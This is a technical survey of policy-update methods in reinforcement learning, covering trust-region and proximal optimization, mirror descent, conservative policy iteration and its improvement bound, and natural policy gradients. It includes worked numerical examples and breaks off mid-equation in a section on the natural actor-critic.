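# Trust regions, mirror descent and proximal updates: from conservative policy iteration to language model fine-tuning

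## Background: policies, distances between them, and three ways to keep an update small

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, without examples of the right answer. The program's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training replaces the policy many times, and the data for each replacement usually come from the old policy, so they are a weak guide to how a very different policy would perform. Since 2002, researchers have developed methods that limit how far the policy may move in one update, with the aim of proving that the update cannot make it worse. Much of the mathematics comes from numerical optimization, where people fitting curves to data had met a similar problem by the 1940s. Modified versions of these policy-update methods now fine-tune large language models, which write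 text one small piece at a time.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the program is in a state s, draws an action a with probability π(a|s), receives a reward r, and moves to a next state whose probabilities depend only on s and a. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones weighted down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

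The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s onward under the policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the program takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. The advantage averages to zero over the actions the policy chooses in that state.

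Policy iteration, the classical way to improve a policy, computes Q for the current policy, then switches in every state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats. Each new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and with finitely many states and actions the procedure ends at an optimal policy. The proof requires exact Q values, though. When Q is estimated from samples, the switch favors actions whose values are overestimated, and it happens in all states at once, so the new policy can easily be worse. Conservative policy iteration, the 2002 method with the first improvement guarantee, replaced the full switch with a partial one.

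Text generation fits the same model with little adjustment. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or fragments of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. The next state is always the current text plus the chosen token, so transitions are not random. In the simplest setup, there is a single reward when the response is complete, and no discounting. The value of a partial response is then the reward it will get on average if the model finishes it. Suppose a partial proof has a 40% chance of ending up correct, and a 70% chance once the model has written a certain next token. If the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, that token has an advantage of 0.3.

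### How far apart two policies are

A modern policy is a neural network, and parameter changes of the same size can change its behavior by very different amounts. For example, a policy with two actions and one parameter θ might choose the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but an equal step from 5 to 6 raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. Researchers therefore usually measure the distance between the policies' action probabilities.

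Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions p and q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation distance TV(p, q) runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from q to p in a single decision changes the expected reward by at most TV(p, q). This is why proofs about policy updates often start from total variation.

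Algorithms mostly work with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two distributions, taken under the first:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q are the same, and infinite when an outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. It is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.99, 0.01), KL(p‖q) is about 1.61 nats and KL(q‖p) is about 0.64.

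Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 )

A small KL divergence therefore forces a small total variation distance. Above 2 nats the inequality is empty, because its right-hand side exceeds 1.

KL divergence also suits text because it adds up over tokens. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, where the expectation is over text written by the first model. An average of 0.001 nats per token therefore adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, for which Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the total variation distance between the two distributions over responses is at most 0.71.

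### Trust regions

When a function f is too complicated to minimize directly, classical methods build a simple model of f around the current point, usually from its derivatives there, and move to the model's minimum. This works well when that minimum is close to the current point and can fail badly when it is not. *On nonlinear optimization since 1959* (Powell, 2009) notes that classical methods may need a good starting point to converge at all.

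Levenberg (1944), in *A Method for the Solution of Certain Non-Linear Problems in Least Squares*, gave an early way to limit the step size when fitting curves by least squares. The standard method replaces each error term with a linear approximation, and its steps were sometimes so long that the approximation no longer held and the fit got worse. Levenberg added a penalty on the squared length of the step and proved that a heavy enough penalty reduces the true sum of squares unless the starting point is already stationary. He left the choice of weight to experience and a few trial values. Marquardt (1963), in *An Algorithm for Least-Squares Estimation of Nonlinear Parameters*, started from a similar complaint, that methods based on Taylor series diverged while steepest descent became "agonizingly slow" after the first few iterations. According to Yuan (2015), in *Recent advances in trust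 region algorithms*, Marquardt independently rediscovered Levenberg's method, and his paper made it popular.

Neither the radius nor the test that now define a trust region appear in Levenberg's paper. Both ideas are present in Trotter, Quandt and Goldfeld (1966), in *Maximization by Quadratic Hill-Climbing*, whose method maximizes a quadratic approximation inside a sphere and changes the step size according to how well the approximation did. Moré (1977), in *The Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm*, rebuilt the least-squares method along these lines, with an explicit bound on the step. The rule turns on one ratio:

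ρ = (actual reduction in f) / (reduction the model predicted)

Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives a standard version. If ρ is below ¼, the radius shrinks to a quarter of its size. If ρ is above ¾ and the step reached the boundary, the radius doubles, up to a cap. Otherwise the radius stays the same. The algorithm accepts the step only if ρ exceeds a small threshold. If not, it stays at the current point and tries again in a smaller region. Suppose the predicted drop is 2.0 and f falls by 0.3. Then ρ is 0.15, and with a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm keeps the step but cuts the radius to a quarter.

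The algorithm evaluates f after every trial step and discards any step that raised it, so a bad model can slow progress but cannot cause an accepted step to increase f.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the model is a surrogate objective, an estimate of a new policy's performance computed from data that the old policy gathered. The counterpart of evaluating f takes much more work, because it means running the new policy and averaging noisy returns until the difference from the old policy is clear. Most of the later algorithms skip this evaluation. They still limit the step, but they fix the limit in advance or adjust it toward a target distance, and they don't shrink the region or undo the update when measured performance falls short. Any remaining protection has to come from a theorem about how wrong the surrogate can be, so it depends on that theorem's assumptions.

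### The proximal point method and mirror descent

The proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970 and Rockafellar developed in 1976, has no model to check. Each step minimizes f itself plus a penalty for moving:

x_new = the x that minimizes f(x) + (1/2η) ‖x − x_old‖²

Here η acts as a step size, and a larger η permits a longer move. Staying at x_old is always an option and incurs no penalty, so each step must lower f by at least the penalty for that step. *Proximal Algorithms* (Parikh and Boyd, 2013) shows that for a convex f (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), the step leaves a point unmoved exactly when that point minimizes f, so the penalty can slow progress but does not change the solutions. It also notes that the iteration converges whenever a minimizer exists. However, each step requires solving another optimization problem.

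Optimization theorists still combine the two ideas. In *Stabilized Proximal Point Method via Trust Region Control*, Li, Gruntkowska and Richtárik (2026) confined each proximal step to a local region. They proved that the objective then falls at a linear rate outside any neighborhood fixed beforehand, without assuming that f is smooth or strongly convex.

Mirror descent makes the step cheap by replacing f with its linear approximation, and it lets the user choose the distance. Nemirovski (2012), in *Tutorial on Mirror Descent*, dated the general scheme to 1979; the standard reference is his 1983 book with Yudin. They described it through maps between a space and its dual, a presentation that Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, found "somewhat hard to understand or even to motivate". Beck and Teboulle proved that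 the method is the same as a much plainer one:

x_new = the x that minimizes ⟨gradient of f at x_old, x⟩ + (1/η) D(x, x_old)

The distance D(x, x_old) is the height of a strongly convex function ψ at x above its tangent at x_old. If ψ is half the squared length of x, the step is ordinary gradient descent, followed by a projection onto the allowed set if x is constrained. If x is a probability distribution and ψ is Σ x ln x, the negative of its entropy, then D(x, x_old) equals KL(x‖x_old).

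The choice of distance matters most when there are many options. For n options and a uniform starting distribution, Beck and Teboulle's analysis bounds the gap to the optimum after k steps by L√(2 ln n / k), where L bounds the entries of the gradient and the step size is chosen to suit k. The bound depends on n only through ln n, which is about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But it requires f to be convex, and it applies to the best point found so far. Any single step may still raise f, because the method minimizes a linear approximation without checking it against f.

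### One update worked through

In a single state with known rewards r(a), the expected reward Σ p(a) r(a) is already linear in the probabilities. Linearizing loses nothing, and the mirror step coincides with the proximal step under KL distance. With the sign turned round for maximizing, the new policy is the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(a) r(a) − (1/η) KL(p‖π_old)

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives r(a) − (1/η)( ln( p(a)/π_old(a) ) + 1 ) − ν = 0 for each action. The log ratio of new to old probability is thus η r(a) plus a constant, and so

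π_new(a) = π_old(a) exp(η r(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. This exponential reweighting formula recurs throughout the later literature. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, since it cancels in Z, so advantages give the same answer as rewards. An action with old probability zero keeps probability zero whatever its reward.

If three actions have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (0, 1, 0), and η = 1, the numerators are 0.5, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, about 1.515, gives the new probabilities (0.330, 0.538, 0.132). The expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.538. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is about 0.122 nats, and the total variation distance is 0.238, just below Pinsker's upper bound of 0.247.

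The old policy was a candidate with no penalty, so the expected reward here must rise by at least KL/η, or 0.122. This argument applies only when the rewards are the true ones and there is a single state. Over several steps, changing the policy also changes which states come up, so advantages estimated along the old policy's path may not accurately describe those along the new policy's path.

### A limit or a penalty

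A trust region would pose the same problem differently: maximize the expected reward subject to KL(p‖π_old) ≤ δ. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a penalty with some weight λ, and the problem becomes the one above with λ = 1/η. Every radius that binds therefore corresponds to a step size. For the three actions:

| Step size η | New probabilities | Expected reward | KL from old policy (nats) |
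|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.419, 0.414, 0.167) | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| 1 | (0.330, 0.538, 0.132) | 0.538 | 0.122 |
| 2 | (0.171, 0.760, 0.069) | 0.760 | 0.450 |
| 5 | (0.011, 0.985, 0.004) | 0.985 | 1.111 |

The table can be read from left to right to find the radius that matches a given penalty, or from right to left to find the penalty that matches a given radius. A radius of 1.204 nats or more doesn't limit the update, so all the probability goes to the second action. Radius and penalty are also linked in the classical trust region. *Trust-Region Methods* includes a theorem of Moré and Sorensen that the best step within a given radius also solves damped equations of the form Levenberg used, for some amount of damping.

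The effect of the penalty depends on which policy it is centered on. A step limit penalizes distance from the latest policy, so a second step of size 1 leads from the table's second row to its third, and further steps carry the policy all the way to the best action. A reference penalty stays centered on the original policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This changes the optimum, so the policy stops at the second row however long training lasts.

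A fixed limit and a fixed penalty also respond differently when the rewards are rescaled. If the rewards are multiplied by ten and η stays at 1, the penalized update puts 99.99% of the probability on the second action and moves about 1.203 nats from the old policy. With a limit of 0.122 nats, the new policy is still (0.330, 0.538, 0.132).

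## 2002: conservative policy iteration and the first improvement guarantee

In a single state with known rewards, a proximal update cannot lower the expected reward. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a comparable guarantee in problems with many states, where the program has to estimate advantages from samples. They wanted a performance measure that rises at every update, a practical test of whether a given update raises it, and a bound on the policy's quality after a reasonable number of updates. They considered the two standard approaches of the time inadequate.

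### Where greedy updates and policy gradients fail

Kakade and Langford multiply every return by 1 − γ, so with rewards between 0 and R, all values also lie between 0 and R. Suppose the program's estimate of V is off by at most ε_max in any state, and the program then switches fully to the policy that looks best under that estimate. The value of a state can then fall, though by no more than

2γε_max / (1 − γ)

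At γ = 0.99 this is 198 times the error. With R = 1, an error of 0.005 therefore allows a loss of 0.99, almost the whole range of values. The bound also depends on the largest error in any state, ε_max, while regression methods for estimating values usually keep only the average error small.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises performance fastest. With an exact gradient and small enough steps, performance rises. But the gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, and estimating the gradient's direction from samples can take extremely long. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, a chain of n states ends at a goal, and two of the three actions move away from it. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps to reach the goal, which is more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Until it does, any sensible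 estimate of the gradient is zero.

Their other example has only two states, and the policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. Learning in the first state makes the policy stay there more, which slows learning in the second. The share of time spent in the second state drops as low as 10⁻⁷, and performance plateaus for a long time, even with exact gradients. A program that learned from samples would also have to wait for visits to the second state.

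### A partial switch

Kakade and Langford changed both the starting states and the update. They assumed a restart distribution μ, from which the program can draw the state where an episode begins. It can be spread over many states, even if the task itself always starts in the same one. The performance measure J_μ(π) is the average value of π over starting states drawn from μ. The update mixes the current policy π with a candidate π′:

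π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

In every state, the total variation distance between π_new and π is at most α, so the mixing weight α limits the size of each step. The mixing rule is still used. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026), for example, applies it to two-player games where the players cannot see the full state.

The improvement depends on the candidate's policy advantage Ā, the average of A_π(s, a) when the states come from running π and the actions come from π′. Later states in an episode count for less, by a factor of γ per step. Because Ā is an average, the candidate does not have to be better in every state. For small α, J_μ rises by about αĀ/(1 − γ). The program can estimate Ā without running π′ for a whole episode, so adding this amount to J_μ(π) gives a surrogate objective.

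The exact change in performance follows from what is now called the performance difference lemma. For any two policies,

J_μ(π_new) − J_μ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × average of A_π(s, a) over the states and actions of π_new

The proof follows π_new from some starting state, multiplies the advantage at step t by γᵗ, and adds up all the steps. On average, the advantage of each action equals (1 − γ)r + γV_π(next state) − V_π(current state). The value of every state after the first appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards, scaled by 1 − γ, minus the starting state's value under π. The scaled sum is, on average, the starting state's value under π_new. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the weights γᵗ add up to that number.

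The lemma is exact, but it takes an average over the states the new policy visits, and the program has data only from the old policy. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's states instead, so an improvement guarantee needs a bound on the error this can cause.

### The bound and its proof

Let M be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected advantage of π′ in that state. Kakade and Langford's Theorem 4.1 gives, for every α from 0 to 1,

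J_μ(π_new) − J_μ(π) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × ( Ā − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)) )

The proof treats the mixture as a coin flip before every decision, after which the program acts by π′ with probability α and by π otherwise. Decisions by π contribute nothing on average, because a policy's own advantages average to zero. When the program acts by π′ at step t, there is a probability of (1 − α)ᵗ that it has not yet acted by π′ in the episode. In that case the state has exactly the distribution it would have had under π, so the measured advantage applies. Otherwise the state distribution could be different, and the expected advantage might be −M where the old policy's states would have given +M, a loss of at most 2M. Multiplying this loss by its probability, 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and summing over all steps with the discount gives the second term in the bound.

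For a full switch (α = 1), the guarantee is nearly useless because Ā cannot exceed M, so the bound can be positive only when γ is below ½.

M is usually unknown, so Kakade and Langford replaced it with R, the largest possible reward, and simplified the denominator. The mixing weight that maximizes the resulting bound is

α = (1 − γ)Ā / (4R)

and it guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the mixing weight is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125, on a scale where the best conceivable performance is 1. The new policy follows the candidate in one decision out of 4,000. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.0025, and the guarantee retains half of it.

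Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003), illustrates the danger with a two-state example. In state i, action 1 gives a reward of ½ and stays in i, while action 2 gives a reward of 1 and moves permanently to state j. In j, action 1 gives ½ and action 2 gives 0. The old policy always takes action 1, and the candidate always takes action 2. Episodes start in i, so the old policy never reaches j, and its data cover only the state where the candidate's choice is good. At γ = 0.99, switching fully to the candidate cuts the value from 0.5 to 0.01. Mixing the two policies improves on the old one only if the candidate's weight α is below about 0.0101.

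In this example the bound in Theorem 4.1 equals the true change in performance for every α, but the prescribed α is still far too small. The policy advantage is 0.005, so the formula gives α = 0.0000125, about 1/800 of the break-even point. Most of that gap comes from using R = 1 in place of M, which is also 0.005 here. Kakade called the prescribed weight pessimistic and thought it sensible to search for a better one in practice.

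### The algorithm and its stopping rule

Conservative policy iteration needs a tolerance ε and a greedy policy chooser, a subroutine that returns a candidate whose policy advantage is within ε of the highest possible. Regression can supply one. It is enough to predict the advantages with an error below ε/2, where the error is the worst over actions but only an average over the states that π visits. This is a much weaker requirement than a small ε_max. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

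1. Call the chooser to get a candidate π′.
2. Estimate the candidate's policy advantage to within ε/3. For each sample, draw a starting state from μ and follow π, stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. In the state where this stops, take an action at random, follow π afterwards and record the return. Multiply the return by the number of actions and by π′(a|s) − π(a|s), then average over the samples.
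3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return π.
4. Otherwise, set α = (1 − γ)(estimate − ε/3)/(4R), replace π with the mixture and go back to step 1.

Subtracting ε/3 in the last step guards against an estimate that is too high. Whenever the algorithm updates, the quantity in the brackets is at least ε/3, so performance rises by at least (ε/3)²/(8R) = ε²/(72R). Since J_μ cannot exceed R, the algorithm must stop after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser. With R = 1, the limit is 7,200 calls for ε = 0.1 and 720,000 for ε = 0.01.

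All this holds with a probability the user sets in advance, because an unlucky set of samples could make an estimate wrong by more than ε/3. The number of samples per estimate grows with R²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, and with the square of the number of actions, which is ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. None of these numbers depends on the size of the state space.

### How good is the final policy?

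When the algorithm stops, no candidate has a policy advantage of 2ε or more. This does not by itself make the policy nearly optimal. The average runs over the states that π visits, and large advantages may remain in states that an optimal policy π* would visit and π hardly ever does. By the performance difference lemma, the optimal policy's lead depends on the advantages in its own states. Kakade and Langford therefore compare the two sets of states. Let D be the task's actual distribution of starting states. Then

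J_D(π*) − J_D(π) ≤ (2ε/(1 − γ)²) × max over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

where d*(s) is the share of its discounted time that the optimal policy spends in s when it starts from D. The last factor is the mismatch coefficient. It equals 1 if μ matches the optimal policy's visits exactly, and it is infinite if μ misses a state that the optimal policy needs.

Suppose μ is uniform over 1,000 states and the optimal policy spends half of its discounted time in one of them. The mismatch coefficient is then at least 500, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is at least ten million times ε. With R = 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 10⁻⁷. The theorem does not depend explicitly on the number of states, but the mismatch coefficient can grow with it. Kakade and Langford suggested choosing μ using prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy visits.

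The improvement guarantee also applies to J_μ, so performance from the task's own starting-state distribution, D, may fall during an update. Kakade and Langford noted that improving both measures at every update is impossible in general. They suggested giving D some weight in the restart distribution but did not prove a result for that case.

### Six premises

The guarantees rest on six premises:

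1. Mixture policies. The new policy is an exact mixture of the old policy and a candidate. The coin-flip argument depends on this, because it needs episodes in which the program has so far acted exactly as the old policy would.
2. A worst case over all states. The penalty uses the largest expected advantage in any state, or the maximum reward in its place, because nothing is known about the states that the new policy will reach.
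3. A restart distribution. The program can begin episodes from μ. The improvement bound holds for any μ, including the task's own starting distribution, but the bound on final quality needs a μ that covers the optimal policy's states.
4. A measured advantage that sets the step size. Before each update the program estimates the candidate's policy advantage from fresh samples, and a smaller advantage leads to a smaller step.
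5. True returns from the environment. The samples contain the same rewards that define performance. If a learned model supplied the rewards, the theorem would guarantee improvement only in the model's score.
6. A rule for stopping. Once the estimated advantage is too small to separate from estimation error, the algorithm makes no further updates.

In 2015, "Trust Region Policy Optimization" removed the first premise by giving a version of the bound that holds for arbitrary stochastic policies.

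### Small steps and stored policies

Conservative policy iteration has been much more influential as a theorem than as a working algorithm, mainly because its steps are so small. In *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014), the original version ran for several million iterations on a problem with 100 states before it stopped. According to *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), conservative methods achieve monotonic improvement at the expense of making only "exceedingly small policy improvements".

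The method also needs more memory with each update. Averaging the action probabilities of two neural networks generally gives a policy that no single network of the same kind can represent exactly, so the program has to keep both. After 7,200 updates, it would be storing 7,201 networks.

Mixing has a theoretical benefit beyond the coin-flip proof. In *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, Scherrer and Geist (2014) showed that if a set of policies contains all mixtures of its members, even an approximate local optimum has a global quality guarantee. The policy sets defined by common parameterizations do not contain all such mixtures, so Scherrer and Geist built a mixture by adding policies one at a time. The resulting algorithm slightly generalizes conservative policy iteration.

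Scherrer also compared conservative policy iteration with ordinary approximate policy iteration, which switches fully to the new policy each time. Ordinary approximate policy iteration reaches its guaranteed quality in a number of iterations that grows only with log(1/ε), while conservative policy iteration may need a number that grows with 1/ε². But the guarantee for full switches contains a coefficient that covers the states reachable under any sequence of policies, whereas the coefficient for conservative policy iteration covers only the optimal policy's states. In some problems the first coefficient is infinite and the second is finite, but the reverse never happens.

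An algorithm can achieve the better coefficient without converging slowly. Scherrer analyzed one that switches fully but keeps its candidates in a queue, so that the newest chooses the first action, the one before it chooses the second, and so on. Its guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than that of conservative policy iteration, and the number of iterations again grows with log(1/ε). It too has to store every policy.

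In simulations on about 800 small random problems, Scherrer replaced the prescribed step with either a fixed weight of 0.1 or a search over larger steps. Both versions did significantly better than full switching, and the one with the search always converged in fewer than 20 iterations. These results are good evidence for partial switches, but not for the theorem's step size. At γ = 0.99, the simplified bound can be positive only for weights up to 0.005, and the fixed weight of 0.1 is twenty times that limit.

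Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, extended work from 2013 that keeps the guarantee and takes longer steps. Their bound for a mixture is

J_μ(π_new) − J_μ(π) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − α²γTS/(1 − γ)²

Here T is the total variation distance between the candidate and the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. S is the gap between the candidate's highest and lowest expected advantages across all states. The 2002 penalty has 2M in place of TS, which is never larger than 2M. For the two-state example, the new bound gives a mixing weight of about 0.0025, 200 times the original, and the actual gain from one update is about 120 times as large. The second premise is only half relaxed, because T is an average but S still depends on the extremes over all states.

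As the policy approaches the optimum, both T and S can shrink, which allows larger steps. Metelli and colleagues proved that their algorithm reaches the optimum in finitely many updates if values are exact, the optimal policy is unique and every state is visited regularly. The original method only approaches the optimum, because its mixing weight is always below 1. Metelli and colleagues also pointed out that neither method is the right choice when values are exact, since ordinary policy iteration can then switch fully to the new policy without risk.

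### A faster schedule and imperfect values

Conservative policy iteration closely resembles the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for constrained optimization. Like mirror descent, Frank–Wolfe uses a linear approximation of the objective, but it doesn't penalize distance. It finds the point that is best under the approximation, however far away, and moves a fraction of the way there. In conservative policy iteration, the linear approximation is the policy advantage, the best point is the greedy candidate, and the fraction is α. *On Connections between Constrained Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2019) makes this link.

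Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find a better step size. If the mixing weight at update k shrinks roughly as 1/k, the number of updates needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The result requires the gap to the best policy in the class to be at most ν times the largest first-order improvement available, plus a fixed error, which means that whenever the policy is far from the best, some candidate has a large advantage. The standard assumptions behind the older rate imply this condition, so the result is strictly stronger.

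The new schedule drops the fourth premise, because its weights no longer depend on a measured advantage. It also loses the guarantee that each update improves the policy, since the theorem bounds only the final gap. The constants are still large. With ν = 1, γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, total cost ranges from 0 to 100, but the part of the bound that shrinks with training is 24 million divided by the number of updates. Sherman and colleagues also addressed the memory problem with a variant that fits one new policy to each mixture and then discards the old ones. This variant never needs more than two networks at a time, but its proven rate is slower, and it requires a set of policies that includes every mixture of its members.

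Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argued in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the theory behind conservative methods relies on accurate values for essentially every state and action, which fails once a program approximates the values with a limited set of functions. This objection is fair for versions that compute the advantage from a fitted value function. It applies less well to the 2002 algorithm, which measures the advantage by running the policy and whose chooser only needs to be accurate on average.

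Eshwar and colleagues' own method changes how the program estimates values. Each new estimate must be at least as high as the previous one in every state and for every action, but no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. The estimate therefore never decreases and never exceeds the true value. A conservative mixture step then comes with a lower bound on the new policy's performance, measured from that estimate. As they state explicitly, the new policy can still be worse than the old one, because the old policy's true value may be well above its estimate.

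They tested the methods on two problems with 50 states each and a known model of the environment. On the problem with sparse rewards, the original conservative policy iteration learned very slowly and did poorly. On both problems, the new value estimates gave the best average results when combined with full greedy switches, ahead of cautious mixing.

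## 2001 to 2014: limits on policy change in robot learning and control

Conservative policy iteration takes small steps because its proof allows for the worst case. Researchers who trained robots had more practical reasons for caution. Each trial on a physical robot takes time, usually needs some human supervision and causes wear. *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) points out that unrestricted exploration can also damage the robot, and that one way to prevent this is to avoid large changes to the policy. Limited data were another reason for caution, because after a few dozen swings of an arm, the program has learned something about those swings but very little about different ones.

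Methods that estimate the value of every state and then act greedily were a poor fit for robots. The state of an arm includes the angle and velocity of every joint, so a few hundred trials cover almost none of the possible states. Values can also jump between neighboring states. For example, a weak motor may be just strong enough to swing a pendulum upright from one position but not from the next. Vijayakumar, Peters and Schaal (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Robots*, thought greedy methods were unlikely to scale to humanoid robots because these methods work poorly with approximate values. Many robotics groups instead adjusted the policy's parameters directly, often starting from a human demonstration.

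### Steepest ascent measured in KL divergence

Let g be the gradient of performance with respect to the policy's parameters θ. Among all small steps of a given length, a step along g raises performance most. But the length depends on the units of the parameters, so rescaling one of them changes the direction of the update. In 2001, Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, replaced this length with a measure of how much the action probabilities change. Kakade was then at the Gatsby Unit in London and built on Shun-ichi Amari's 1998 work on natural gradients. The new measure uses the Fisher information matrix,

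F = average of ∇ln π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s)ᵀ

where the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy produces. For a small step Δ, this matrix gives the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the same states:

KL(π_θ‖π_θ+Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The direction that raises performance most for a given KL divergence is F⁻¹g, the natural policy gradient.

In the background section's two-action example, the first action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If this action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the ordinary gradient is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at θ = 0 and 0.0066 at θ = 5, so learning slows by a factor of 38. F is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 everywhere. A natural step of size η adds η to θ, which multiplies the odds of the first action by e^η. The exponential reweighting formula gives exactly the same policy.

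The approximation of the KL divergence is accurate only when the two parameter values are close. For a step from θ = 0 to θ = 1, it gives 0.125 nats; the true value is 0.120. For a step from θ = 5 to θ = 0, it gives 0.083 nats, but the true value is 0.653, about eight times as large.

Kakade proved two results that connect natural gradients to policy iteration. Both use an estimate of the advantage of the form f(s, a) = w·∇ln π(a|s), with weights w that fit the action values as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. For a small step size β,

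π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) (1 + β f(s, a)) + terms of order β²

which is exponential reweighting to first order. For policies whose log probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalization, an infinitely long step leads to the greedy policy under f. The natural gradient therefore starts out toward the same policy that a greedy update would jump to.

Neither result gives a safe step size. If the gradient is exact and F is invertible, a short enough step improves the policy, and Kakade noted that a line search can find one. In reinforcement learning, though, a line search requires running several new policies and comparing their noisy returns. Conservative policy iteration, published a year later, provided a formula for the step size.

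In the two-state problem where ordinary gradients get stuck on a plateau, natural gradients reached the optimal policy about ten million times faster. In Kakade's Tetris experiment, greedy policy iteration improved quickly and then got much worse, for reasons nobody had explained. The natural gradient improved more slowly but did not collapse. Ordinary gradients did poorly, although they eventually caught up on a board of half the height. These results support following the natural gradient's direction, but they do not prove that a fixed step size is safe.

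The Fisher matrix F is only guaranteed to be positive semidefinite, as Thomas pointed out in *GeNGA*, so it may not be invertible, and the usual update is undefined when it isn't. This happens, for example, when a policy has one parameter per action and adding the same number to every parameter leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kakade had this problem as his policies became deterministic, and he added a small multiple of the identity matrix to F at every step. He nevertheless describes F as positive definite, as do Deisenroth and colleagues.

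### Distances between whole trajectories

Kakade had averaged F over the states that the policy visits, but acknowledged that other choices were possible. Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, gave a reason for the average by starting from probability distributions over whole trajectories. A trajectory τ is the complete sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is

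p(τ) = p(s₀) × product over t of π(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

The starting-state and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the log ratio. This leaves

KL(p_old‖p_new) = sum over t of the average KL( π_old(·|s_t) ‖ π_new(·|s_t) )

with states from the old policy. The program can therefore compare two distributions over trajectories without a model of the robot.

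For small policy updates, the Fisher matrix of the trajectory distribution is the sum of the matrices for the individual decisions. In long episodes, this sum is close to Kakade's F multiplied by the number of time steps, so both matrices give nearly the same update direction.

Bagnell and Schneider of Carnegie Mellon University called their update covariant because its direction in the space of policies does not depend on how the programmer chose the parameters. Kakade had doubted that his version was covariant, because rescaling the parameters changed his learning curves, and he blamed the weighting by visited states. But under a linear change of parameters, the Fisher matrix F and the gradient g change together, so the policy update stays the same. A more likely cause is the identity matrix that he added to F, because its effect depends on the units of the parameters.

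Bagnell and Schneider reported large improvements over ordinary gradients on some problems. However, covariance concerns the direction of a step, and a step that is too long can still make the policy worse. In the same year, they worked with Kakade and Andrew Ng on *Policy Search by Dynamic Programming* (2003), which presented a method with a performance guarantee. The method assumes that the user knows roughly how often a good policy visits each state, much as conservative policy iteration assumes a suitable restart distribution.

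### Natural gradients by regression

A policy with 70 parameters has a Fisher matrix with 4,900 entries, and a robot can supply only a few hundred episodes to estimate them. *Natural Actor-Critic* (Peters and Schaal, 2008) avoids estimating the matrix by using a theorem from Kakade (2001). When f(s, a) = w·∇ln π(a|s) is fitted to the advantages, the best-fitting weights w are the natural gradient. The method therefore finds w by regression and moves the parameters along it.

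The episodic version needs just one equation per episode. If every episode starts in the same state, then

w · (sum over t of ∇ln π(a_t|s_t)) + v₀ = return of the episode + noise

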